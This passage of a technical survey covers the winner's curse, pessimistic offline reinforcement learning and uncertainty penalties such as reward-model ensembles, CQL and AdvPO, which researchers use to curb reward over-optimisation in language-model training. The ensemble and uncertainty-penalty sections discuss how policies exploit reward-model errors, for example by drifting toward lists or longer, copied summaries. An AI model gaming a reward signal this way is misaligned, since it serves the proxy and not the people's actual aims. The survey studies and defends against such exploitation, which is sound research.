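|---|---|
| −1.0 | 2.00 |
| 1.0 | 1.69 |
| 1.5 | 0.93 |
| 1.9 | −4.8 |

The correction disappears when there is a clear winner. In a near tie it can be very large, because even a very poor treatment that, on rare occasions, beat 1.9 would usually do so by a small margin. The corrected confidence interval also becomes very wide. With a runner-up at 1.5, it runs from −5.5 to 3.8, compared with 0.04 to 3.96 for the usual 95 percent interval.

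This interval has the right coverage for whichever treatment wins. An analyst who needs the right coverage only on average over possible winners can use a *projection* interval, which is wide enough to cover every treatment's true value at once. It is 2.0 ± 2.24 for two treatments and would be 2.0 ± 3.28 for fifty. Andrews and colleagues also propose a hybrid that limits how long the interval can become in a near tie. In simulations based on their two applications, the hybrid was typically shorter than either of the other intervals.

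*Selective inference is easier with p-values*, a 2024 paper, describes the same weakness in terms of significance tests. In its version of the conditional test, the smallest p-value must be less than the significance level times the next smallest. At the 10 percent level, a smallest p-value of 0.001 would fail if the next smallest were 0.005, even though either would be strong evidence on its own.

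Andrews and colleagues applied their corrections to an experiment that tested offers to match people's charitable donations. Their corrected estimates for the best-performing offer were below the conventional confidence intervals. They also applied the corrections to neighbourhoods selected by estimated economic mobility. The corrected estimates were again lower than the conventional ones, but still strongly indicated a benefit from moving to the selected areas. In simulations based on the same data, a common form of shrinkage reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

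These methods require unbiased estimates, so Bastani and colleagues argue that they do not extend to policies that use a predictive model to tailor actions to individuals. In the treatment-strength example, there is no noise to correct for, so the error of 0.95 would remain.

### Choosing a policy whose gain can be confirmed

*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* proposes choosing policies that have both a large expected gain and a good chance of passing a significance test on held-out data. The test uses a z-score, the IPW estimate of the gain divided by its standard error. A policy very different from the earlier one will match few records, so its gain may be large but impossible to confirm.

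With one treatment and a control, the method changes each person's probability of treatment in proportion to

expected benefit / variance of the IPW estimate of that benefit,

until the probability reaches 0 or 1. A single setting scales all these changes. Increasing it moves from the policy with the highest expected z-score to the one with the highest expected gain.

For example, suppose a trial assigned 200 people to treatment or control by coin toss. The outcome averages 0.5 with treatment and −0.5 without it. Its standard deviation is 2 for half the people and 10 for the rest.

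| Policy | Gain per person over the coin toss | Expected z-score |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Treat the low-variance group, toss a coin for the others | 0.25 | 2.50 |
| Treat the low-variance group, treat the others with probability 52% | 0.26 | 2.55 |

Treating everyone is best for the patients, but this trial would probably not confirm the gain. Assigning treatment by coin toss in the high-variance group removes that group's noise from the comparison, because the old policy did the same. The third policy has the highest expected z-score possible with these data.

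The paper tests the method on data from an experiment in which a US pharmacy chain sent about 680,000 patients one of 22 text messages about flu vaccination, or none. A random-forest model predicted that choosing the best message for each patient would raise the vaccination rate by 20 percent. On about 203,000 held-out patients, the IPW estimate of the increase was 3.5 percent, which was not statistically significant. Only about 4.5 percent of those patients would have records in which the message sent matched the policy's choice. The inference-aware method found a policy with a similar estimated increase that was significant at the 95 percent level, and another with about half the increase that was significant at the 99 percent level.

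These significance levels may somewhat overstate the evidence, because the paper evaluates a range of policies on the same patients and then highlights two that pass. To avoid this problem, it recommends choosing one policy before looking at the test outcomes. The held-out test is still essential, because the model also greatly overestimated how well the inference-aware policies would do.

The method needs the same known probabilities and overlap as IPW, and reasonable estimates of each action's average outcome and variance. The paper also gives a formula for the highest expected z-score that any policy could reach on a given test set. If this maximum is below the significance threshold, the data are probably too noisy to confirm an improvement from any policy.

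## Pessimism: choosing by a lower confidence bound

Developers sometimes have to choose a policy without trying it first, using a fixed dataset in which some actions are common and others hardly appear. Researchers call this problem *offline* reinforcement learning when the policy makes a sequence of decisions. *Pessimism* means scoring each action at the low end of the plausible range for its value, instead of at its estimated value.

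### A hundred barely tested actions

Suppose each trial of an action either succeeds or fails, and the action's true reward is its probability of success. One action has a true reward of 0.6 and has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 trials. A hundred other actions each have a true reward of 0.5 and have been tried only once.

The *greedy* rule picks the action with the highest estimate. About fifty of the hundred single trials will succeed, which gives those actions an estimate of 1, so the greedy rule picks one of them. That action's estimate is 0.5 too high, and its true value is 0.1 lower than that of the well-tested action. The greedy rule avoids this mistake only if all hundred trials fail, which has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰.

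The lower-bound rule first subtracts an uncertainty allowance, G, from each estimate. For independent rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives

G = √(log(2k/δ) / (2n)),

where n is the number of trials of the action, k is the number of actions and δ is the accepted probability that any estimate is off by more than its allowance. The table uses k = 101 and δ = 0.05.

| Action | Estimate | Allowance G | Lower bound |
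|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 trials | 0.60 | 0.064 | 0.536 |
| One trial, a success | 1.00 | 2.04 | −1.04 |
| One trial, a failure | 0.00 | 2.04 | −2.04 |

The lower-bound rule therefore picks the well-tested action. Another action would need 20 successes in 20 trials to overtake it. If every action had the same number of trials, the allowances would be equal and both rules would make the same choice.

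Shrinkage could also solve this problem but, unlike the lower-bound rule, it needs a suitable prior. If the analyst assumed beforehand that every success probability between 0 and 1 was equally likely, the posterior mean after one success would be 0.67, and the analyst would still pick an action tested only once.

### The guarantee

Write r(π), r̂(π) and G(π) for the averages of r, r̂ and G over the actions that a policy π takes. Suppose no estimate is off by more than its allowance, and let π̂ be the policy that maximises r̂ − G. Then for any comparison policy π,

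r(π̂) ≥ r̂(π̂) − G(π̂) ≥ r̂(π) − G(π) ≥ r(π) − 2G(π).

The first and last steps use the limit on the error. The middle step holds because π̂ has the highest lower bound. Rearranging gives

r(π) − r(π̂) ≤ 2G(π).

The shortfall against any comparison policy is therefore at most twice the average allowance under that policy. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) give a short proof of this kind in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, which they believe was already folklore. They add that the result holds whatever the structure of the problem.

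For the greedy policy, the same steps give

r(π) − r(greedy) ≤ G(π) + G(greedy).

This limit includes the uncertainty about the greedy policy's own choice, which tends to be large because uncertain estimates are more likely to come out highest. In the example, with the well-tested action as the comparison, the limit is 0.13 for the pessimistic rule and 2.10 for the greedy rule. The greedy rule's limit is uninformative because no shortfall can exceed 1.

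The first step of the proof also shows that the chosen policy's lower bound, r̂ − G, is no higher than its true reward. A developer who reports this bound therefore avoids an inflated estimate, as long as the allowances are large enough.

The chosen policy may still be worse than another available policy. If one of the hundred actions were worth 0.9, the pessimistic rule would still pick the action worth 0.6. The guarantee would allow this shortfall of 0.3, because its limit on the shortfall against the better action is 4.08.

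### What the data must cover

The guarantee is useful if the data contain enough trials of the actions one good policy would take, even if they do not cover bad policies. Theorists measure this coverage with a *concentrability coefficient*, C, the largest ratio of how often a policy takes an action to how often that action appears in the data.

The example has 1,100 trials, so C is 1.1 for a policy that always takes the well-tested action and 1,100 for one that always takes the same barely tested action. *All-policy* coverage requires a low C for every policy, while *single-policy* coverage requires it only for the comparison policy, usually the best one. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar problem to introduce single-policy coverage.

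If a policy always takes one action, and the dataset contains N trials, N/C of them are trials of that action. The guarantee then becomes

shortfall ≤ √(2C × log(2k/δ) / N).

Quadrupling the data with the same coverage halves this limit, and so does cutting C to a quarter with the same amount of data.

According to *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), theorists have gradually replaced the assumption of all-policy coverage with single-policy coverage. The paper studies data in which labellers compare whole sequences of actions, and gives a guarantee that depends on coverage of individual steps instead of whole sequences. For example, suppose that at each of ten steps, the data contain a good policy's action half the time, and actions do not affect later situations. The coverage coefficient is then 2 for individual steps and 2¹⁰,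 or 1,024, for whole sequences.

### Decisions in sequence

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extended the lower-bound rule to sequences of decisions. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, starts at the last step and works backwards. For each action in each state it computes

estimated reward + estimated value of the next state − G,

and then picks the action with the highest result. The value of the next state already includes the deductions for later steps, so the deductions add up along the path.

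If the allowances are large enough, the chosen policy falls short of the best policy by at most twice the sum of the average allowances at the steps the best policy would take. With 50 steps, rewards between 0 and 1, and an average allowance of 0.01 at each step, the shortfall is at most 1 point out of a possible 50.

The proof splits the shortfall into three parts. The first is the overestimation of the chosen policy, which Jin and colleagues call *spurious correlation* because the same data determine both the errors and the policy. This is the winner's curse, and subtracting the allowances prevents it from adding to the shortfall. The second is uncertainty about the best policy's path, which no algorithm can remove without more data. The third is optimisation error, which is zero or negative if the algorithm always picks the action with the highest estimate.

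For problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features, the allowance is

G = β × √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ).

φ is the feature vector for a state and action, Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the records, and β sets the size of the allowance. If each state-action pair has its own feature, the allowance reduces to β/√(n + 1), where n is the number of records for that pair. When the records cover the best policy well, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of recorded sequences. Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm has a better worst case for linear problems, apart from factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

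### Conservative Q-learning

It is difficult to calculate a reliable allowance for each action when a neural network estimates the values. *Conservative Q-learning* (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, changes the training loss instead. It adds the penalty

α × (average Q under the new policy − average Q under the data),

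where both averages use states from the dataset. This lowers the values of actions that the new policy favours and raises those of actions that are common in the data. The main version replaces the first average with log Σ exp Q, a smooth approximation to the highest value.

Consider one update in a table of values. Let π(a) be the probability that the new policy takes an action and π_D(a) the action's share of the data. The terms of the loss that involve this action's value are

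α × [π(a) − π_D(a)] × Q + ½ × π_D(a) × (Q − target)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives

Q = target − α × [π(a)/π_D(a) − 1].

If action A makes up 90 percent of the data and action B 10 percent, and the new policy takes each half the time, the penalty lowers B's value by 4α and raises A's by 0.44α. The average value under the new policy falls by 1.78α, but A's value may now be too high.

*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies this average reduction as the Pearson χ² divergence between the two policies, which is never negative. With bootstrapping, the reductions accumulate over later steps. If each step lowers the value by 1.78α and the discount factor is 0.99, the total reduction is 178α.

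Kumar and colleagues prove that the estimated value of the whole policy is a lower bound if α is large enough to outweigh the sampling error. Without the term that raises values, their method gives a lower bound for every action but underestimates more. Their proofs cover tabular, linear and some non-linear models, but not deep networks in general.

They checked the bounds on three datasets for a simulated hopping robot. The table shows the predicted value minus the policy's actual return. BEAR is an earlier method that keeps the new policy close to the data.

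| Method | Medium-expert data | Mixed data | Medium data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | −43 | −11 | −7 |
| CQL, only lowering values | −151 | −23 | −157 |
| Lowest of 20 critics | +24,050 | +2,470 | +885,000 |
| BEAR | +66 | +1,399 | +4 |

Taking the lowest estimate from several critics works well on some tasks when an agent can collect new experience, as in TD3, but here even 20 critics greatly overestimated the values. Critics trained on the same records can all be wrong about actions that the records lack.

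Kumar and colleagues also compared scores on D4RL, a set of offline benchmarks on which an expert scores about 100. For a hopping robot, with data from a random policy and an expert, CQL scored 110.5 and the best alternative 11.1. The difference was much smaller when all the data came from one policy. On one such dataset, for a running robot, CQL scored 44.4 and an alternative 45.5.

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports that only CQL improved on simple imitation in tasks with a robotic hand. But on one of those tasks, imitation scored 56.9 and the better version of CQL scored only 40.3. The results on Atari games were also uneven. When trained on 1 percent of an earlier agent's experience, CQL scored 14,012 on Q*bert, while the best alternative scored 384. With 10 percent, other methods did better than CQL on Seaquest and Asterix.

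CQL's deduction depends on each action's share of the data, not on the number of records. In a single state, the deduction for a policy that always takes the expert's action is α if that action makes up half the data and 9α if it makes up a tenth. Adding random data can therefore increase the deduction even if the number of expert records stays the same, whereas a count-based allowance would not change. This is consistent with a test in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, in which CQL's performance on two robots fell as the share of random data rose.

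### Learning from comparisons

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, applied pessimism to reward models. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model. An example with four actions shows how a greedy policy can fail however many comparisons there are. The weights are −1 on the first feature and 0.1 on the second. (A further feature in the original is zero for every action.)

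| Action | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | −0.9 |
| B | 1, 0 | −1.0 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0.0 |
| D | 0, 1 | 0.1 |

Labellers compare A with B many times but B with C only once. C is better, but there is a 27 percent chance that the labeller prefers B. If so, maximum likelihood, the usual fitting method, gives the first feature a large positive weight, which makes A and B look better than C and D. The greedy policy then picks A or B and loses at least 1 point. More comparisons of A with B do not help, because both actions have the first feature, so the expected shortfall stays at about 0.27 or more. Zhu and colleagues prove that it is at least 0.1.

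The pessimistic method considers every set of weights that is reasonably consistent with the comparisons, and scores each policy by its lowest reward under any of them. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so the method measures rewards relative to a baseline, which could be C in this example. A single comparison doesn't rule out that A and B are far worse than C. D differs from C only in the second feature, and the many comparisons of A with B give a precise estimate of that feature's weight. With enough comparisons, the method picks D, the best action.

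No labeller compared D with anything. Coverage in this model therefore depends on whether the comparisons determine the weights that a good policy relies on, and the data need not contain that policy's exact responses. With d features and n comparisons, the shortfall is at most proportional to √((d + log(1/δ))/n) times a measure of how poorly the data cover the comparison policy's features.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that Gao and colleagues had already observed this failure when gold reward fell during optimisation. The link is loose, because the example relies on a mistaken label, while the labels in Gao and colleagues' experiments had no noise. A reward model's features usually change during training, and the method cannot be applied directly to a neural network. Practical versions have to approximate the uncertainty, for example by training several reward models.

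### Allowances that are too wide or too narrow

The guarantee of at most 2G is of little use if G is much larger than the actual error. Hoeffding's inequality can make G too large because it allows for the greatest variance possible within the range of rewards. An exact calculation for success-or-failure data would let an untested action overtake the well-tested one after 14 straight successes instead of 20.

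The difference can be much larger over many steps. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls a Hoeffding allowance "overly pessimistic" because it is proportional to the number of steps. It recommends a Bernstein allowance, which is mainly proportional to the estimated standard deviation of the sum of the reward and the next state's value. With 50 steps and a standard deviation of 2, the main part of the Bernstein allowance would be about 25 times smaller than the Hoeffding allowance. A Hoeffding allowance would need about 625 times as much data to become that small.

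Another way to reduce the deduction, used by CQL, is to bound the value of a whole policy instead of the value of every action. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (2025) explains that this is possible for an actor-critic algorithm, which fixes a policy before evaluating it and so needs a lower bound only for that policy. An algorithm that picks actions after computing all the estimates needs a lower bound for each action, because it might choose any of them.

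*Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) analyses policies that may take only actions with enough support in the data. It divides their shortfall into the loss from excluding other actions, the error in the value estimates and the loss from the pessimistic deduction. If the best action is excluded, the resulting loss remains even when the estimates are perfect.

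An allowance can also be too small, in which case the guarantee no longer applies. Bastani and colleagues' treatment example has no sampling noise to allow for, so the pessimistic rule would make the same bad choice as the greedy rule.

*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) limits the average overestimation when a set of candidate models may omit the true one. If this happens with probability at most δ, one term in the limit is

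2δγ² × R_max × d_max / (1 − γ)³,

where γ is the discount factor, R_max is the largest reward per step and d_max, which is at most 1, measures how far the true model can be from the pessimistic candidates. With δ = 0.05, γ = 0.99 and d_max = 1, this is about 98,000 times R_max, although no policy can earn more than 100 times R_max. To bring the term down to R_max, δ would have to be about one in two million. This is only an upper limit, so the actual overestimation could be far smaller, but a 95 percent confidence set gives little formal protection over long horizons.

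### Problems on which pessimism loses

Pessimism does worse than other rules if the well-tested actions are the bad ones. Xiao and colleagues compare it with the greedy rule and with *optimism*, which picks the action with the highest upper bound. Reversing the sign of G in the proof above gives the limit for optimism.

| Rule | Maximises | Shortfall against π is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | r̂ − G | 2G(π) |
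| Greedy | r̂ | G(π) + G(chosen policy) |
| Optimistic | r̂ + G | 2G(chosen policy) |

Pessimism works well if the data contain many trials of at least one good action, and optimism does if they contain many trials of every bad action, which is enough to rule those actions out. Xiao and colleagues prove that, when the number of trials of each action is fixed, all three rules have nearly the best possible worst-case performance, which depends on the action with the fewest trials.

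They also prove that no rule is close to the best on every problem. If a rule leans towards one of two actions, it does well when that action is better and badly when the actions' values are swapped. For any rule, there are problems on which its expected loss is arbitrarily many times that of another rule with a near-optimal worst case.

Pessimism may still be the best choice for most problems. Suppose chance determines which m of k actions have unlimited trials, and the others have one trial each. The limit on the shortfall is then lower for pessimism than for optimism with a probability of at least

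1 − m!(k − m)!/k!.

This is 50 percent for two actions and 99.6 percent for ten actions, five of them well tested. In simulations that measured actual losses, pessimism was the best of the three rules on nearly every problem once there were many actions. The calculation assumes that how often an action was tried is unrelated to its value. Pessimism should do better if the people who collected the data usually chose well, and worse if they usually chose badly.

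Xiao and colleagues also find that pessimism is nearly optimal, while the greedy and optimistic rules are not, if the loss on each problem is judged relative to how hard it is to estimate the best action's value. This describes when pessimism is useful, but someone who cares only about the size of the loss has no obvious reason to judge it that way.

*UNIQ* (2026) cites earlier work for the stronger claim that, without pessimism, offline learning can need data that grows exponentially with the number of steps, even with good coverage. This cannot be true if the data cover every policy well, because G is then small for the greedy choice too, so the case for pessimism depends on uneven coverage.

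### Optimism when new data will come

An agent that scores uncertain actions low may never try them and so never learn which are good, as can also happen with underestimated values in Q-learning. An optimistic agent tries them, and each trial reduces the allowance for uncertainty.

Suppose one of the hundred barely tested actions is worth 0.9 and the agent has 100,000 choices to make. Always taking the action worth 0.6 would miss about 30,000 successes. Trying each of the hundred actions 50 times would lose fewer than 500 successes and would almost certainly identify the best one. The agent would then gain about 28,500 successes over its remaining 95,000 choices. An optimistic rule could do better by dropping bad actions sooner.

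*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, explains that Jin and colleagues' allowance has the same formula as the bonus that optimistic algorithms add to encourage exploration, but with the sign reversed.

For learning from comparisons, Zhu and colleagues suggest asking labellers about pairs whose feature differences are poorly covered by the data. In the four-action example, labellers would compare A or B with C or D, which would soon correct the mistaken weight. A developer can therefore collect labels where uncertainty is greatest and release a policy with a high lower bound.

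An agent that starts with a fixed dataset and later collects its own experience may need to switch from subtracting an uncertainty term to adding one. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this setting. *UNIQ* is for fixed datasets, so it always subtracts, but by an amount that varies between states. It trains several critics and uses their calibrated disagreement to estimate how much to subtract in each state. This can avoid unnecessary deductions where data are plentiful, but it depends on the critics disagreeing where they are wrong.

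## Reward-model ensembles and other uncertainty penalties

The lower-bound rule subtracts an allowance that depends on how often each action appears in the data. A language model rarely writes the same long response twice, so developers cannot count trials. They need another measure of uncertainty, U, that is high for responses the reward model is likely to misjudge. They then optimise the policy against

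r̂(y) − λ × U(y),

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The guarantee for lower bounds applies only if λ × U is at least as large as the error. Developers can't check this without knowing the true reward, so the case for these penalties rests mainly on experiments.

### Three ways to combine an ensemble

An *ensemble* is a set of reward models trained for the same task with different random seeds. If they give a response very different scores, at least some of them must be wrong about it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three rules for turning the models' scores into one:

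- the mean of the scores
- the minimum of the scores
- the mean minus λ times the variance, where the variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean

The table applies these rules to two responses, with λ = 0.5.

| Response | Scores from five models | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 3.4 | 3 | 3.28 |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 3, 10 | 3.8 | 2 | −1.08 |

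The mean rule picks B because one model gives it a 10, although the other four models score A higher. The other two rules pick A.

The minimum and the variance penalty can also select different responses. If B's scores were 5, 5, 5, 5 and 12, every model would score B above A, and the minimum rule would pick B. The variance rule would still pick A, because B's variance of 7.84 would reduce its penalised score to 2.48. The variance penalty counts an unusually high score against a response as much as an unusually low one.

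Both conservative rules also need the models to score on a common scale. Bradley-Terry training does not guarantee this, so one model might score every response to a prompt ten points higher than the others. This would not change which response has the highest mean, but the minimum would never come from that model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, solve this by adding a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each comparison, which pulls their average towards zero.

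### Ensembles against a gold reward model

Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters and proxies with 7 million to 1.3 billion. In some experiments they reversed 25 percent of the training labels to imitate disagreement among human labellers. Each ensemble had five proxies that started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data. They differed only in the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples.

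With 44-million-parameter proxies and best-of-n up to n = 12,500, all three ensemble rules (mean, minimum and variance penalty) improved the final gold reward. The gain over an average single model was up to about 30 percent with clean labels and up to about 75 percent with noisy ones. These gains were measured at the largest n, where a single model has already over-optimised, so a developer who would have stopped at a smaller n would gain less. Gold reward declined under the mean when the labels were noisy, but not under the minimum or the variance penalty.

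In reinforcement learning with PPO, using the ensemble's minimum reward or penalising its variance reduced over-optimisation but did not prevent it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of gold reward. With a single reward model and noisy labels, preventing over-optimisation required a KL coefficient of 0.2, and the final gold reward was considerably lower.

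Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance of the five models' scores. With noisy labels, it rose about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on the mean, but only about 20 percent when it was trained with the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean had moved towards responses whose scores varied more between models, as one would expect if it was exploiting individual models' errors.

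The argument for using the minimum of the ensemble's reward estimates is that it exceeds a response's true reward only if every model overestimates that response.

### Errors that the models share

An error shared by every model in the ensemble shifts all their scores together, so it does not change their variance, and taking the minimum score does not remove it.

Averaging reduces only the errors particular to each model. If each model's error has variance σ² and any two models' errors have correlation ρ, the error of the mean of k models has variance

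σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k].

The table applies this to the normal model from earlier sections, with a variance of 1 for both the true reward and each reward model's error. It shows the share of the apparent gain from optimisation that is real, which is 50 percent with a single reward model.

| Correlation between errors | Five models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 71% | 80% |
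| 0.5 | 63% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 52% | 53% |

Five models with a correlation of 0.25 do better than any number with a correlation of 0.5, so making the models less correlated can help more than adding models. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, a fourth model noticeably improved on three, but a fifth made little difference.

Eisenstein and colleagues made their reward models differ more by varying the pretraining as well. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 with different seeds at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each version five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task at each size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant and writing summaries consistent with a source text. The first two used human comparisons.

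The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. The largest ones averaged 71.4 percent on the Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But they often disagreed about which response was best. When two of the largest models each chose from the same 64 summaries, they picked the same one 43 percent of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 26 percent if they did not.

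The winning summaries scored an average of 2.88 with the model that picked them, 2.63 with models from the same pretraining seed, and 2.35 with models from other pretraining seeds. The average before selection was 0.67. Rescoring the winners with models from other pretraining seeds therefore shows 0.53 points of overestimation, while rescoring them with models from the same seed shows only 0.25. The full overestimation could be larger, because all 25 models were trained on the same comparisons.

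Ensembles that varied the pretraining seed also chose better summaries. With n = 64, the summary chosen by a single model beat one from the unoptimised policy 85.3 percent of the time, as scored by a larger reward model. The mean rule raised this to 87.3 percent for five models with different fine-tuning seeds. For five with different pretraining seeds, the mean rule gave 90.0 percent and the minimum rule 88.3 percent. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, although the conservative rules did slightly better with the smaller models on this task.

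Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further. The next table shows the assistant's average score under the larger reward model after training against the smallest reward models. The ensembles used the mean rule. A lower KL coefficient lets the policy move further.

| KL coefficient | Single model | Ensemble, fine-tuning seeds | Ensemble, pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
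| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Varying the pretraining seed delayed and reduced the decline but did not prevent it. With the largest reward models, the ensembles' results were still improving at a coefficient of 0.01, but the reward model used to measure those results was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles. When Eisenstein and colleagues instead used PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those comparisons, as the judge, they saw more evidence of decline as the policy moved further.

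They also found five changes in style that the ensembles did not prevent. Lists made up about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected assistant responses in the preference data, but about half of the policy's responses after training. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers.

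Labellers slightly preferred longer summaries, and optimisation greatly amplified that preference. The data contain no such preference for lists, so that error probably comes from how the models generalise. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well for responses near the boundary between preferred and rejected, but tend to underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same way.

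These findings are less favourable than Coste and colleagues', perhaps partly because a proxy can match a gold model's labels more easily than people's. Greater variety in Coste and colleagues' ensembles cannot explain the difference, because the members of those ensembles also shared a pretrained model.

### Cheaper ensembles and weight averaging

Running five reward models takes about five times as much computation as running one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces this by giving a single 1.3-billion-parameter network three final layers, each producing a score. In PPO experiments with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, gold reward rose and then fell with an ordinary reward model, but fell less with the version that had three final layers.

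Reward models that share a network and differ only in their final layers can disagree only about how to weigh the features that the network computes. Each member of the ensemble can instead have its own LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the shared network. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes earlier work in which ensembles of adapters protected against reward hacking better than ensembles of final layers. This fits the evidence from varying pretraining seeds that ensembles work better when their members have less in common.

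In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models and averaged their weights into one network. They intended this to help with the change in responses during reinforcement learning and with inconsistency in human preferences.

If the models are close together, averaging their weights is almost the same as averaging their scores. Write δ_i for the difference between model i's weights and the average weights. For small differences,

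score from model i ≈ score from the average weights + slope × δ_i,

where the slope is the rate at which the score changes with the weights. The differences add up to zero, so the average of the models' scores is approximately the score from the average weights. The merged network therefore approximates the mean rule at the cost of running one model.

This approximation would not hold for models pretrained separately, because their weights could be far apart. Weight averaging therefore suits models that share a pretrained starting point, which are the most likely to share errors. The merged network also produces only one score, so there is no disagreement from which to calculate a penalty.

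### Uncertainty from the last layer

Other methods estimate uncertainty from a single reward model. The last layer uses learned weights to turn a hidden state, e, into a score. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate how uncertain those weights are:

U = b × √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e).

M is a small multiple of the identity matrix plus the sum of eeᵀ over both responses in every training comparison, and b sets the overall size of U. Jin and colleagues use the same allowance for linear problems, with known features instead of the hidden state. U is low for a response whose hidden state resembles many in the data, and high for one with an unusual combination of features. A developer can calculate M⁻¹ in advance, so U adds little computation when scoring a response.

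Zhang and colleagues prove that the error is at most U plus a constant if the network is infinitely wide and meets a further technical condition. In a real network, the hidden state may omit something that matters. If a right answer and a wrong one have the same hidden state, they get the same score and the same U.

The formula also builds M from the hidden states themselves, although comparisons give information only about differences in reward. In the four-action example from the previous section, labellers compare A with B many times but B with C only once, so the comparisons give almost no information about the feature that A and B share. With 1,000 comparisons of A with B and one identity matrix added to M, the formula gives B an uncertainty of 0.03b. Building M from the differences between compared responses would give 0.71b. A large enough b would still cover the error but would increase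 the deduction for every response in the same proportion.

Subtracting U from each response assumes the worst about each one separately. Zhang and colleagues instead look for the one set of last-layer weights, among those consistent with the data, that is worst for the policy as a whole. They call the method AdvPO, for adversarial policy optimisation. It compares the policy with a set of acceptable reference responses, such as good answers written by people. If g is the policy's average hidden state minus the average for the reference responses, the deduction is

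b × √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g).

For example, suppose b is 1, M is the identity matrix and the policy gives two responses equally often, with hidden states (1, 1) and (1, −1). Scored separately, each response has a deduction of 1.41. Their average hidden state is (1, 0), so the policy's deduction is 1 if the reference average is zero. It is smaller because an error in the second weight that raises one response's score lowers the other's by the same amount. If the reference responses also average (1, 0), the deduction is zero, because any error in the weights changes the average scores of the policy and reference responses equally.

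In a test with known true rewards, U tracked the gap between the reward estimate and the true reward. Zhang and colleagues also report that AdvPO outperformed standard PPO and earlier uncertainty penalties on assistant dialogues and Reddit summaries, in an evaluation that included human judgements.

### Caution: penalising unfamiliar responses

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, borrow an idea from exploration. A "curious" agent trains a network to predict features of the situations it meets, and seeks out situations where the predictions fail because they are probably new. *Caution* uses the same signal to avoid unfamiliar responses:

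1. Take the hidden state from an intermediate layer of the reward model as the target.
2. Sample ordinary responses from the language model, and train a second network to predict the target for each.
3. For each new candidate, measure the squared distance between the prediction and the target, and subtract a multiple of it from the reward model's score.

They trained the predictor on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and used it to choose among up to 512 responses from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They also tested it on MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, a varied collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The table shows the highest accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512.

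| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

Yu and colleagues report a 15.5 percent improvement on GSM8K, but this compares peak accuracy with the penalty to final accuracy without it. The penalty adds 9.6 percentage points at n = 512, and 3.3 points if the best n is chosen for each method. They also write that accuracy rises with every increase in n, but their table shows it falling by 1.5 points after its peak.

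The reward model's score contributes little to these results. Adding it to the penalty raises final accuracy by 0.8 points on GSM8K, but lowers it by 1.8 points on MATH-500 and 11.1 points on BIG-Bench Hard. On the latter two benchmarks, the best of the three rules ignores the score and picks the most typical response. This is hard to describe as a lower confidence bound on the reward, because such a bound starts from the score, and on these benchmarks using the score makes the choice worse.

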